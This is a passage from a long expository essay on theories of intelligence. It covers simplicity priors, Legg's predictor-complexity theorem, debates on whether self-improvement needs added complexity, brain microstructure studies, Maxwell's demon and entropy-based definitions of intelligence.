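His proof looks less secure than his experiment. In the proof, a hypothesis counts as succeeding at every task for which it permits all the correct answers. But his definition requires a hypothesis to pick out exactly the correct answers in the situations that a task covers. For any set of situations, each hypothesis does that for just one task, so if all tasks are equally likely, no hypothesis has an advantage. This resembles Hibbard's result that no agent beats another when all environments of a given size count equally.

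The experiment doesn't depend on that assumption, but it tests a narrow kind of brevity, because the program could use only "and", "or" and "not" on single digits. In a language that already had a symbol for addition, the shortest formula might have been "the last four digits are the sum", which is right every time. The experiment also tests choosing a single shortest formula, whereas Solomonoff's predictor combines many hypotheses.

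Michael Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, argues that a hypothesis's simplicity depends on the language in which it is written, while its success on new cases depends on what it permits. If a language had a symbol for every possible fact, one symbol would be enough to express any hypothesis, so all hypotheses would be equally simple. Short hypotheses do tend to work in practice, which Bennett attributes to how vocabularies are selected. Real languages have limited vocabularies, and both engineers and natural selection favour those in which widely useful, weak constraints can be expressed briefly. On his account, brevity is therefore correlated with success but does not cause it.

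The claim that all hypotheses could be equally simple relies on measuring simplicity by counting symbols. In a language with a million symbols, specifying one of them takes about 20 bits. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the standard reason to count bits, which is that at most 2^*k* predictors can have a description of *k* bits or fewer. A predictor that is wrong a tenth of the time has about one chance in 38,000 of getting 100 random examples all right. There are at most 1,024 predictors of up to 10 bits, so the chance that any predictor this bad gets all 100 right is below 3%. Among the million or so predictors of up to 20 bits, dozens of bad ones might do so by luck.

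This is a real argument for short hypotheses, but it also supports part of Bennett's position. Brevity protects against lucky guesses by limiting the number of candidates, so any list of 1,024 hypotheses gives the same protection if the learner fixes it before seeing the data, however long the hypotheses are in a natural language. Whether the list includes the true hypothesis depends on how well the language suits the world.

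### A perfect compressor that never acts

Suppose a machine only compressed data, but could compress any data as far as possible. It would predict the weather, the stock market and the next sentence of a novel as well as anything could. Choi would count it as intelligent, because he thinks a measure of intelligence should capture the capacity behind achieving goals without specifying any goals. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the machine would get only the rewards that something gets if it never acts, like the crystal.

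A machine that only compresses may need just a short addition to become a very capable agent. AIXI, the agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, combines Solomonoff's predictor with a rule for choosing actions by their expected reward. The rule is short, and nearly all the knowledge is in the predictor. Without the rule, a compressor has no preferences among the outcomes it predicts, and it can't choose an experiment to find out what its data leave open. It therefore isn't intelligent in the sense of being good at achieving varied ends, although it has much of what an intelligent system would need.

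Adding the rule also takes some care. A machine that has only watched people will have learned that umbrellas and rain go together, and can predict either from the other. If it then treats its own actions as more of the same data when it plans, it may leave its umbrella at home to prevent rain. AIXI avoids this by treating its actions as inputs to the environment and predicting what follows from each.

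## Whether greater intelligence requires greater complexity

A fossil and a photograph are complex but can't achieve anything, so complexity is not sufficient for intelligence. It may still be necessary. *The harnessing of complexity*, a post on an internet forum, defines complexity as the amount of information needed to describe a system, and treats it as obvious that intelligence requires complexity and something more. A star may be complex, for example, but it doesn't make good decisions. The post therefore uses the term "targeted complexity" for the use of flexible, adaptive systems to create tools that solve difficult tasks.

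The star supports only half of this position, because showing that intelligence requires complexity also means ruling out intelligent things that are simple. For that, the author relies mostly on defining intelligence as our relative ignorance of how a system makes its decisions. Few people would call Sunfish, a 111-line chess program, intelligent, because they can follow its method. They are more inclined to use the word for a large neural network, and don't hesitate to use it for the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen.

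If intelligence is our ignorance of a system, a very simple system can hardly be intelligent, because it is too easy to understand. But a chess player who moves at random is unpredictable and will still lose to Sunfish. The author also accepts that a being who knew everything about the universe would find nothing in it intelligent. Carlsen would still win his games if such a being existed, so the definition leaves out the ability people want to explain.

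### Matching the environment

Ashby's law of requisite variety, from the theory of control, gives a better argument that greater intelligence requires greater complexity. Under this law, a controller needs at least as much variety as the thing it controls. If eight diseases each respond to a different drug, a doctor with four drugs must leave at least four untreated.

Variety here means the number of different states or responses, which can be large even when the system has a short description. For example, the rule "give the drug with the same number as the disease" works for eight diseases or a million, as long as there is a drug for each. *Intelligence as the Capacity to Overcome the Complexity of Information* (2025), a short conference paper in philosophy, therefore replaces variety with complexity. According to its "Law of Requisite Complexity", only a complex system can model, control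 and adapt to a complex environment. The paper concludes that anything intelligent needs high structural and functional complexity.

One of the paper's own examples is a problem for the new law. A gas in equilibrium has an enormous number of molecules, but three parameters are enough to fix its state. The paper uses this to show that having many components doesn't always make a system hard to control. But the gas also has a huge Kolmogorov complexity, and a piston and a heater can still control it. The complexity a controller needs seems to depend on which features of the environment matter for its purposes.

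The paper also states a weaker and a stricter version of the law. The weaker version says that the controller's complexity should ideally match or exceed that of its environment, while the stricter one requires the controller to be more complex. The stricter version can't be right in general, because two people can each have a useful model of what the other will do, but they can't each be more complex than the other.

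### The argument against self-improvement

If every gain in ability required a gain in complexity, a mind cut off from the world might never be able to make itself more intelligent. Yudkowsky sets out this argument in *Complexity and Intelligence* in order to refute it. It has two premises:

1. A closed program, which takes in nothing from outside and has no source of true randomness, cannot raise its own Kolmogorov complexity.
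2. A program needs a higher Kolmogorov complexity to solve more problems.

It seems to follow that a closed program cannot learn to solve more problems, however long it works on its own code.

The reason for the first premise is that the original program already describes everything it will turn into. Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates an artificial biology, runs a tournament among 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. The winner may have a very intricate body, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the length of the program, because the program specifies it exactly. If someone made a few million random changes to the simulation from outside, the complexity would rise sharply, because a description would then have to list the changes.

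The argument for the second premise comes from the halting problem. No program can work out, for every program, whether it eventually stops. A solver may be right about all programs up to a certain size, but that size can't exceed the solver's own complexity by more than a small constant. So to handle larger programs, a mind supposedly has to take in complexity through its senses.

### A machine that numbers its copies

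Peter de Blanc found an exception to the claim that a machine can't produce anything more complex than itself. Suppose a machine builds a copy of itself that is identical except that its model number is one higher. Each copy does the same, so the line of descendants contains infinitely many different machines. Only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first. So at some point, a machine no more complex than the first builds one that is more complex than the first, and therefore more complex than its builder.

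The millionth machine needs only about 20 bits more than the first, because 20 binary digits are enough to write any number up to a million. McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), agreed that the example was correct but cited a theorem that limits it. Under this theorem, the complexity of a program's output can exceed the combined complexity of the program and its input by no more than a small constant.

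The same limit applies to a closed program inspected partway through a run. The original program and the number *t* are enough to describe its state after *t* steps. After a trillion steps, *t* adds about 40 bits to the description. The premise about closed programs therefore needs a small correction, but the correction doesn't allow large gains in complexity.

McCabe thought that Kolmogorov complexity was the wrong thing to worry about. A billion personal computers probably have a complexity within a few orders of magnitude of a single one, since they can be described by adding the short instruction "make a billion of these" to the description of one. Their capacity for useful work is far more than a few orders of magnitude greater. He added that any real device takes in a huge amount of complex input, so it isn't a closed system.

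### Why more complexity need not help

Yudkowsky's main reply is that the argument treats a requirement as a cause. The halting result implies that a program which can handle everything up to size *N* must have a complexity of roughly *N* or more, but not that raising a program's complexity lets it handle more. For example, storing a million coin tosses in a program makes it about a million bits more complex but no better at mathematics.

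The halting result also limits what a system of a given complexity can do, but actual minds are unlikely to come close to that limit. Yudkowsky says he would be astonished if a Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer) with 500 internal states could solve the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states. If most systems fall that far short of what their complexity allows, they could improve a lot without becoming more complex.

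He also doubts that the senses could supply the missing mathematical ability. With unlimited memory, a closed program could write out every possible sensory experience of a given length and its own reaction to each without becoming more complex. Anything it would learn from a proof written in the sky, it could learn from the same proof in its list. A light in the sky that flashed the right answers to the halting problem might be more useful, but the program couldn't check the answers and would trust them only if someone had built it to.

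This part of the reply is more convincing for mathematics than for most other things people do. A closed mind can imagine every possible planet but can't find out which one it is on, and Yudkowsky grants that looking at the stars is good for that. Finding food or curing a disease depends on such facts, so a closed mind would do badly in many environments. But it lacks specific information about its surroundings, and adding a million random bits would raise its complexity just as well without helping it.

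*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* answers a Twitter user's later version of the argument. The user defines intelligence as the ability to predict the world correctly, and claims that a better predictor is always more complex, because a program's complexity would not have been the minimum if a simpler program predicted equally well. One commenter points out that this confuses the shortest program that predicts equally well with the shortest program that behaves identically, mistakes included. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the latter, and a program that behaves differently may be both shorter and better.

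The same commenter gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred measured points on the ball's path, each with two coordinates, and joins them with straight lines, so it needs 200 numbers. Another calculates a parabola from five numbers, which give the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. The second program is shorter and more accurate. The post makes the more general point that an ideal reasoner may have a fairly short description, while a bad one can need a long description just to specify how it goes wrong.

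Another commenter proposed a reading on which the claim is true. If a program is the shortest that reaches a certain accuracy, any more accurate program must be at least as long, since it also reaches that accuracy. But as a reply noted, a program that people write is unlikely to be the shortest possible at its level, so it can become better without becoming longer. Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't count running time. If efficiency is part of intelligence, a program that rewrites itself to give the same answers a thousand times sooner becomes more intelligent, but it may not become more complex.

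### A civilisation in 400 bits

Yudkowsky's most vivid example is a program of about 400 bits that runs on a computer with unlimited memory. The program simulates a universe in which life appears on a planet and evolves intelligence. Its inhabitants develop science, build computers and spread through space, and after an immense time they form a single network of minds far beyond any human mind. The programmer then sends them a mathematical problem and explains how to reply.

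The civilisation as a whole has a complexity of only 400 bits. The programmer's brain is far more complex in this sense, and so is a single mind inside the civilisation, just as Earth is more complex than the universe. Yet the civilisation can solve problems that neither the programmer nor the single mind could.

If the programmer sent this civilisation a program much like the one that created it and asked whether the program ever stops, the inhabitants might never find out. The halting result implies that they could not answer this question for some 400-bit programs, but they could still know vastly more mathematics than any human.

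Nobody knows whether a 400-bit program could really produce life, and no real computer has unlimited memory. The example also concerns only one kind of complexity, refuting the claim that greater intelligence needs a longer shortest description. The civilisation has more working parts than any brain, and it is extremely deep by Charles Bennett's measure because its history takes so long to compute. The example therefore leaves open whether intelligence needs many parts or a long history.

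### Programs that ran out of steam

Researchers also had a practical reason to doubt self-improvement, one that didn't depend on Kolmogorov complexity. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reports that decades of attempts to build self-improving programs had failed, and that many in the field had come to call the idea "the bootstrap fallacy". The best-known attempts were Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko, which worked well at first but then stopped making new discoveries. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier written of a "complexity barrier" that self-improving machines would need to cross.

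Hall asks whether there is a level of ability from which a mind could improve itself without limit. Chimpanzees learn a good deal but will never build an artificial chimpanzee, so they are presumably below any such level. An individual person may be slightly below it. But Hall argues that the scientific community has no apparent upper limit on what it can learn, because it can replace the assumptions that hold its individual members back. Evolution also continued past single cells, though by analogy with AM it might have stopped there.

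These examples make a threshold plausible, although Hall describes it as a level of ability and doesn't measure complexity. Brain size alone doesn't seem to mark the threshold, since Hall reports that Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than those of modern humans but their technology barely changed for 100,000 years. The success of science doesn't settle the question about closed systems either, because scientists constantly take in new information from experiments.

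### Legg's theorem

A theorem supports the claim that intelligence requires complexity. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked whether a simple program could learn to predict every sequence up to some high level of complexity. Solomonoff's predictor can do this in theory, but no program can compute it, so Legg considered only predictors that are ordinary programs.

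Such a predictor reads the first digits of an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s and names the next one. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. It can use as much time, memory and data as it needs. Some program must be able to generate the sequence. Legg proved that if a predictor *p* learns every such sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to *n*, then

K(*p*) > *n* − *c*,

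where K(*p*) is the predictor's own Kolmogorov complexity and *c* is a constant that stays the same for all predictors and all values of *n*.

The proof uses a program that runs the predictor to get its guess for the next digit, outputs the opposite digit, and repeats this forever. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong. Since the program consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

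Suppose the extra instructions take 50 bits. A predictor of 300 bits then fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most 350 bits. A predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits must be longer than 950 bits, because a shorter one, or one of exactly 950 bits, would fail on at least one of those sequences.

Legg also showed that a predictor doesn't need to be much more complex than this. About 1,020 bits plus another constant are enough to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits. Most of those bits store the number of programs, up to 1,000 bits long, that go on producing digits forever. The predictor runs all these programs side by side, waits until that number of them have produced enough digits, and copies one whose output has matched the sequence so far. Without the stored number, it might wait forever for a program that had got stuck.

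This comes much closer to a law of requisite complexity than an analogy with control. Legg extends it to reward-seeking agents, because they have to predict which actions will bring rewards. He concludes that very powerful predictors and agents must be complex if they are programs that someone could run.

### Why the theorem and the reply are both true

According to the theorem, every predictor with this guarantee is complex. Yudkowsky replies that greater complexity doesn't necessarily increase ability. A 1,000-bit program containing 950 random bits is consistent with both claims, since it is complex enough to satisfy the theorem's condition but may predict almost nothing.

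Legg's theorem, together with the limit on closed programs, does imply a ceiling on self-improvement. Within any practical number of steps, a closed program of 300 bits can't turn itself into one that learns every sequence up to 1,000 bits. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* mentioned the theorem for this reason and thought the argument against self-improvement might be "onto something".

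But the ceiling applies to a guarantee of learning every sequence, and a simple predictor can still learn many complex ones. A program that always predicts 0 is about as short as a program can be, yet it learns a sequence of a million coin tosses followed by 0s forever, because it makes no mistakes after the first million digits. A slightly longer program that looks for repetition can learn any sequence that repeats the same million tosses forever. Both sequences have a complexity of about a million bits.

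Legg proved a stronger result, that a single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the first *n* digits in fewer than 2^*n* steps, for all large enough *n*. This limit is very generous, allowing about 10³⁰ steps for the first 100 digits. Any sequence that requires a complex predictor is therefore one that nobody could compute for long in practice. The environments a mind is likely to meet will seldom, if ever, contain such a sequence.

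The theorem also has little effect on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which takes a weighted average over environments instead of requiring success in all of them. In the example with invented lengths, the sequence that defeats the 300-bit predictor may have a complexity of 350 bits, which would give it a weight of only 2⁻³⁵⁰ as an environment. The predictor may also fail in other environments, but the theorem doesn't imply that it must.

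The short predictor is extremely slow, however. After seeing *n* digits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps each. For *n* = 100, that is about 10³⁰ programs with about 10³⁰ steps each. Short programs can be very general if they have unlimited time, but a system that has to answer within a second can't search through so many possibilities. It may need stored knowledge or specialised parts instead, which would make it longer. The need for speed seems a better reason than the theorem to expect intelligent things to be complex, although we can't infer from it how complex they have to be.

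Legg also showed that, for any consistent system of mathematical axioms that can express the guarantee, there is a level of complexity beyond which no proof can show that a particular program has it. If there were such a proof, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. The predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the theorem. Legg estimated this limit at around 1,000 bits and concluded that work on very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental. But a designer whose program only has to predict sequences that a computer can generate quickly doesn't need a proof that covers all the others.

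### Sparser brains and higher scores

Nobody can measure the Kolmogorov complexity of a brain, so researchers looking for a link between complexity and intelligence use other kinds of complexity. In *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter predict differences*, Genç, Fraenz and colleagues (2018) studied the fine branches through which nerve cells receive and send signals, using a form of MRI that tracks the movement of water in the brain. The branches restrict this movement, so the scan gives an estimate of how densely they fill the cortex and how widely their directions vary.

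The researchers scanned 259 healthy adults aged 18 to 40 in Bochum, Germany, and gave them a test that involved completing visual patterns. They then repeated the analysis with 498 people from the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-imaging study, who had taken a different test of the same type. These are the correlations with test scores, after allowing for age and sex.

| Property of the cortex | Bochum, 259 people | Connectome Project, 498 people |
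|---|---|---|
| Density of branches | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Variation in their direction | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Total volume | 0.20 | 0.19 |

People with higher scores tended to have a larger cortex with sparser and less widely spread branches. Genç and colleagues think this may be because a growing brain makes far too many connections and later removes about half of them. On this view, a brain that has removed more of the useless ones separates signals from noise better and needs less energy. The scans didn't count connections or measure how fast anyone's brain worked, so this explanation is only a suggestion.

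The correlations are small. The largest, −0.21, accounts for about 4% of the differences in scores. When Genç and colleagues entered all the measures into one statistical model, branch density still contributed significantly in both groups, but variation in direction did so only in Bochum.

Lower density also doesn't necessarily mean fewer branches in total. If one person has 5% more cortex than another, with branches that are 3% less dense, the first person still has about 2% more branch material. The result is evidence against the idea that a more tangled cortex is more intelligent, but it doesn't show that intelligent people's brains have fewer parts.

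*Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* reports that people with higher IQ scores have larger, more complex dendrites (the receiving branches) on their pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell in the cortex. In a computer model, cells with larger dendrites tracked the timing of incoming signals more precisely. The study measured the size and branching of individual cells, while Genç and colleagues estimated how tightly branches are packed into the tissue, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

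Both findings could be true. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, a review, reports that during normal development dendrites grow while the cortex expands and its cells become less densely packed. Adults who differ in intelligence might differ in a similar way, with larger cells spaced further apart, but testing this would require taking both measurements in the same people. The review also reports that dendrites are more extensive at 80 than at 50. Since people generally do worse on pattern tests at 80, larger dendrites alone can't make someone better at these tests.

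A later study did not find a brain-wide link between mental test scores and either of the properties in Genç's study. Brito, Cabeen and Laidlaw (2025), in *General Microstructure Factor Analysis of Diffusion MRI in Gray-Matter Predicts Cognitive Scores*, used scans of about 1,000 people from the Human Connectome Project. They combined estimates from 68 regions of the cortex into one factor for branch density and another for variation in direction. Neither factor was significantly related to scores on any of seven mental tests, which included vocabulary, working memory and processing speed. A third factor, for freely moving fluid, was related to scores on vocabulary, reading and a card-sorting task.

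None of the seven tests was a pattern test, so this isn't a direct failure to replicate the earlier result. The factor for direction also captured less than a quarter of the variation between people, so it may have missed differences in particular regions. But if sparse wiring made brains more efficient in general, we would expect at least a few of the tests to show some sign of it.

### Learning from complex data

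Complexity might matter elsewhere, in the data a system learns from. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained separate copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on the output of cellular automata such as Rule 110. Each copy saw rows of black and white cells produced by a single rule and learned to predict later rows. They then froze each copy's inner layers and trained only the input and output layers on new tasks: easy and hard puzzles with changing shapes, the game of Nim, and predicting moves in strong players' chess games.

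They measured the training data's Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct pieces in a sequence. For the puzzles and Nim, they recorded how quickly a model reached a set accuracy, and for chess, how accurate it became.

| Task | Result measured | Correlation with data complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzles | Speed of learning | 0.73 |
| Hard puzzles | Speed of learning | 0.39 |
| Nim | Speed of learning | 0.63 |
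| Chess moves | Final accuracy | 0.44 |

Models that had learned from more complex patterns also made more use of earlier rows, although the latest row is always enough to work out the next one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that learning to look for longer patterns helped the models with the new tasks. When they shuffled the rows, the models took much longer to learn the easy puzzles, so complicated rows alone did not give the same benefit.

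Zhang and colleagues conjecture that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity", but their own results suggest that this is too simple. Some chaotic rules, including 105, 146 and 150, produced complex data but led to poor results on the hard puzzles and chess. They infer that the best data lie between order and chaos, where patterns are hard to predict but still exist. The evidence for a decline at the chaotic end comes from fairly few rules, and the overall correlation between complexity and performance was positive on every task.

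Kolmogorov complexity would not have revealed these differences. Every rule in the experiment fits into eight bits, one for each possible combination of a cell and its two neighbours. If the starting rows are the same length, the shortest program that generates the most complex data is therefore hardly longer than the one that generates the simplest. The data differed in how much structure a learner with limited computing power could find, which is closer to what epiplexity measures.

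I have found no exact replication, but a later experiment tests a similar idea on larger models.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated patterns on a small grid, using randomly chosen neural networks as the rules. They trained models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters on these patterns, then on ordinary text, mathematics or computer code. The early training lowered the models' final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 4 to 6% in most comparisons. It also helped more than the same amount of early training on text.

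Lee and colleagues measured the patterns' complexity by how far gzip could compress them. Models later trained on web text did best with patterns that compressed to no less than half their original size, while models later trained on computer code did best with more regular patterns, which compressed to 30 to 40%. Code itself compresses to about 32% and web text to 60 to 70%, so the most useful patterns were roughly as complex as the material the models learned next. The effect on reasoning was modest. The share of school mathematics problems that a model solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

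These experiments mainly varied the complexity of the data, but Zhang and colleagues also compared models with 67,000, 85 million and 708 million parameters. On data from Rule 110, the larger models reached a lower prediction error after seeing less data. This suggests that a larger system can learn complex patterns from fewer examples, which fits the idea that extra parts save time. However, parameter count is only a rough measure of a model's complexity, and the comparison covers only three sizes and one rule.

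## Intelligence as the production of order

People sort books, build walls and plant crops in rows, while weather and decay mix things up again. One might therefore define intelligence as the power to create order in matter. Physics seems to offer a way to measure order, as low entropy. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system practically never falls. If an intelligent being could make it fall, intelligence would have a physical effect that nothing else has.

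### A demon and a one-molecule engine

In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being who guards a door between two chambers of gas at the same temperature. The being lets fast molecules through to the right and slow ones through to the left. The right-hand chamber heats up and the left-hand one cools, although nobody has done any work on the gas, and an engine could then run on the temperature difference. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, called the being a demon and thought of it as purely mechanical, with no bearing on how minds affect matter. But later physicists kept asking whether intelligence could get round the second law of thermodynamics.

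The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard (1929), in *On the Decrease of Entropy in a Thermodynamic System*, reduced the puzzle to a single molecule. According to Still, in *To Work is to Think*, he had finished the work by 1922. His engine runs in a cycle:

1. One molecule bounces around in a closed cylinder, which its surroundings keep at a temperature *T*.
2. Someone slides a partition into the middle and notes which half the molecule is in.
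3. The partition becomes a piston. The person connects it to a weight, so that the molecule lifts the weight as it pushes the piston into the empty half.
4. The molecule now has the whole cylinder again. The person takes the piston out and starts over.

A single molecule in a volume *V* exerts an average pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. Letting it expand from half the cylinder to the whole yields at most *kT* ln 2 of work. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so lifting an apple one metre would take roughly 350 billion billion cycles.

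The energy comes from the heat of the surroundings, and the person adds only one bit of information about where the molecule was. The average work is also exactly proportional to the average information when the partition is placed elsewhere. If it cuts off a quarter of the cylinder, finding the molecule yields 0.81 bits on average, and the work averages 0.81 times *kT* ln 2.

Szilard then showed that the engine doesn't need a person. The person only sets a lever to match the molecule's position at one moment. The lever stays put while the molecule moves on, so it works as a memory. A non-living device can also set the lever, and Szilard calculated that one such device produces just enough entropy to offset what the engine removes. The title of his paper refers to "intelligent beings", but his analysis requires only a measurement and a memory.

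### Where the demon pays

Readers usually take Szilard to mean that measurement is the step that must use energy. Zurek (2003), in *Maxwell's Demon, Szilard's Engine and Quantum Measurements*, reached the same figure for a quantum version of the engine, at least *kT* ln 2 per bit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, pointed instead to resetting a memory. When a computer resets a bit to 0, whatever its earlier value, two possible states of the memory become one. The basic laws of physics don't allow distinct states to merge, so the difference between them must pass into something else, usually as heat. For a random bit, that heat is at least *kT* ln 2.

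Charles Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011) applies this to Szilard's engine. In principle the demon can find the molecule without producing any entropy, but its memory then holds a record of which side the molecule was on, "left" or "right". To return to its starting state for the next cycle, the demon has to erase that record, which takes exactly as much work as it gained.

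The philosophers John Earman and John Norton tried to design a demon that never erases anything. If the molecule is on the right, the demon runs a routine that ends by changing its memory, which is known to hold "right", to "left". If the molecule is on the left, the demon runs another routine and leaves the memory unchanged. Each routine is reversible on its own. Bennett replies that both routines lead back to the same first instruction, and that merging two paths into one amounts to erasure.

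Earman and Norton (1998) raise a more basic objection in *Exorcist XIV*. They point out that Szilard assumed the demon obeys the second law and inferred from this that acquiring information must produce entropy. If the demon does obey the law, that is enough to stop it without a theory of information, and if it doesn't, such a theory won't stop it either. Bennett accepts that this objection has some merit, but he defends Landauer's principle as a way to explain how the demon fails and to correct the widespread belief that every measurement must dissipate energy.

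Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure*, again attributes the compensating entropy increase to measurement. A gas molecule is a quantum object with no definite position until something confines it, so sliding in the partition is already a measurement. Halving the molecule's space doubles the spread of its momentum, and if one identifies entropy with that spread, the entropy rises by *k* ln 2. The amount is right, but the calculation seems doubtful because it starts from the smallest momentum spread that quantum theory allows in such a box. A molecule at room temperature has a far wider spread because of its heat, and halving the box would hardly change that spread.

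Which of these accounts is right matters little for a definition of intelligence. On all of them, the demon produces at least as much entropy as it removes, and any mechanism that can measure, remember and act could replace it. Bennett deliberately replaces it with a mechanism to keep questions about intelligence out of the physics. He also explains that a computer that saves a copy of its input can do any deterministic calculation without merging states, and so could in principle run with almost no increase in entropy. The entropy a thinker produces therefore doesn't show how much thinking it has done.

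### Feeding on negative entropy

Erwin Schrödinger's *What is Life?* (1944) gave order a central place in biology. A living thing keeps moving and exchanging material long after a lifeless object in the same surroundings would have stopped. Everything that happens inside it produces entropy and brings it closer to equilibrium, which for an organism means death. Eating and breathing delay this. Schrödinger thought that the exchange of atoms couldn't explain how, because one nitrogen atom is as good as another. He wrote that an organism feeds on "negative entropy".

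He meant this in an exact sense. Entropy equals *k* log *D*, where *D* measures disorder, so negative entropy, *k* log(1/*D*), measures order. Animals take in highly ordered compounds and return them in a degraded form, and plants get their order from sunlight.

The physicist Francis Simon objected that this doesn't explain why people can't live on charcoal or powdered diamond. Schrödinger agreed. Coal, together with the oxygen needed to burn it, is also extremely well ordered, so order alone doesn't make something food. He added that for an audience of physicists he would have discussed free energy, the energy available for work.

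Schrödinger was explaining life, but his account also suggests a definition of intelligence: a system is intelligent to the degree that it lowers entropy locally. "Locally" is necessary because total entropy still rises. The definition is exact, applies to anything made of matter, and seems to fit builders and librarians.

### Ice, refrigerators and storms

If intelligence is the production of order, measured as a fall in entropy, then a freezing pond is far more intelligent than any librarian. Freezing a kilogram of water releases about 334,000 joules at 273 kelvin. Dividing the heat by the temperature, as Schrödinger does for melting, gives a fall in entropy of about 1,220 joules per kelvin, or roughly 10²⁶ bits. A librarian who puts a million randomly shelved books into alphabetical order removes about 18 million bits. Freezing five million water molecules removes as much, and they would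 form a speck of ice far too small to see.

A refrigerator can freeze water on a warm day by pumping heat from the water into the kitchen, where entropy rises by at least as much as it falls in the water. The thermostat gives the refrigerator something like an aim, but making ten times as much ice wouldn't make it ten times as intelligent.

One could exclude ice by requiring a system to keep itself away from equilibrium, as Schrödinger's organisms do. An ice crystal is inert once it has formed. But a hurricane meets this requirement for as long as it can transfer heat from the sea to the much colder air high above. However, larger winds determine where it goes, and if they carry it over land, it weakens and does nothing to get back to the sea.

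The American physicist Jeremy England has described driven systems that come closer to looking purposeful. In one example, particles sit in a warm liquid under a light of one colour. In some arrangements they absorb that light well, and the energy can push them over a barrier into a new arrangement. They then lose the energy as heat and can't easily go back, because the heat would have to gather again. Changes in which the particles absorb and dissipate a lot of work therefore tend to last, and over time the particles may drift into arrangements that look adapted to the light. In one simulation by England and colleagues, particles that formed and broke bonds under a rhythmic push settled into structures that resonated with it.

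England calls this tendency dissipative adaptation. Only some driven systems show it, but it may help explain how lifeless matter came to behave in lifelike ways. The definition of intelligence still fails, because the particles become good at absorbing only the kind of push that shaped them, and nothing in the process would let them work towards anything else.

### Knocking a building down

The definition also fails for intelligent acts that leave more disorder behind. A demolition engineer works out which columns of a tower block to cut, and in what order, and brings it down without breaking a window across the street. If the building weighs 10,000 tonnes and falls 20 metres on average, the fall releases about two billion joules, nearly all of which ends up as heat. This raises entropy by about as much as melting five or six tonnes of ice. An engineer who botched the job and flattened the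 neighbouring houses would produce a similar amount of entropy.

In physical units, the disorder of the bricks is a tiny part of the total. Even if describing where each of a million pieces landed took a hundred bits per piece, the sum would be far less than the entropy change when a barely visible grain of ice melts. One could ignore heat and count only visible order, on the grounds that this is what people care about, but people often want less of it. Card players shuffle the deck, and a spy encrypts a message so that it looks like noise.

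The argument for the definition is that intelligence brings about otherwise unlikely results, and unlikely arrangements of matter have low entropy, so intelligence lowers entropy. This wrongly equates unlikely results with low physical entropy. Success depends on somebody's goals, while physical entropy does not. Very few of the ways explosives could leave a street would clear one site and leave the houses on either side undamaged, but that outcome doesn't have especially low entropy. Yudkowsky's negative entropy relative to a preference ordering counts the demolition as an achievement, but only because it takes the engineer's preferences into account.

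A recent theory also has to bring in goals. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) divides, roughly, the work that an agent's influence extracts from its surroundings by the information the agent irreversibly processes in doing so. The result doesn't have to be orderly. But the ratio covers every kind of influence, so the paper adds a separate measure of the work that serves a goal, to judge performance on a task.

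### A force towards more futures

Two researchers have proposed almost the reverse, that intelligent behaviour comes from maximising entropy. They mean the entropy of a system's possible futures, not its present disorder. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) start from a familiar effect in physics. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its molecules have more possible arrangements when it is slack. They replace present arrangements with the paths a system could follow over a time *τ*. The causal path entropy of a starting state *X* is

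S(*X*, *τ*) = −*k* Σ P(path | *X*) ln P(path | *X*),

summed over all possible paths (the original has an integral, because the paths are continuous). The force on a system in state *X*₀ is then

F(*X*₀, *τ*) = *T*c × the gradient of S at *X*₀.

The gradient points in the direction in which path entropy rises fastest, and the "causal path temperature" *T*c sets how strongly the system moves that way.

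Suppose a walker in a corridor of five cells steps left or right at random, except that at either end it has to step back in. Over two steps, a walker in the middle has four equally likely paths, or 2 bits of path entropy. A walker next to the middle has 1.5 bits, and one at either end has 1 bit. A force toward higher path entropy therefore pushes the walker to the middle.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated the force in four simple systems.

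- A particle in a box moved to the centre.
- A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and kept it balanced, although the force acted only on the cart. From the upright position, the pole needs less energy to reach other angles.
- A disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, and the smaller disc drove out a third one that had been stuck inside. This imitated puzzles that test whether chimpanzees and crows use tools.
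- Two discs in separate compartments lined up and pulled both ends of a string at the same time, which brought an object within reach. The masses and drag were such that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone.

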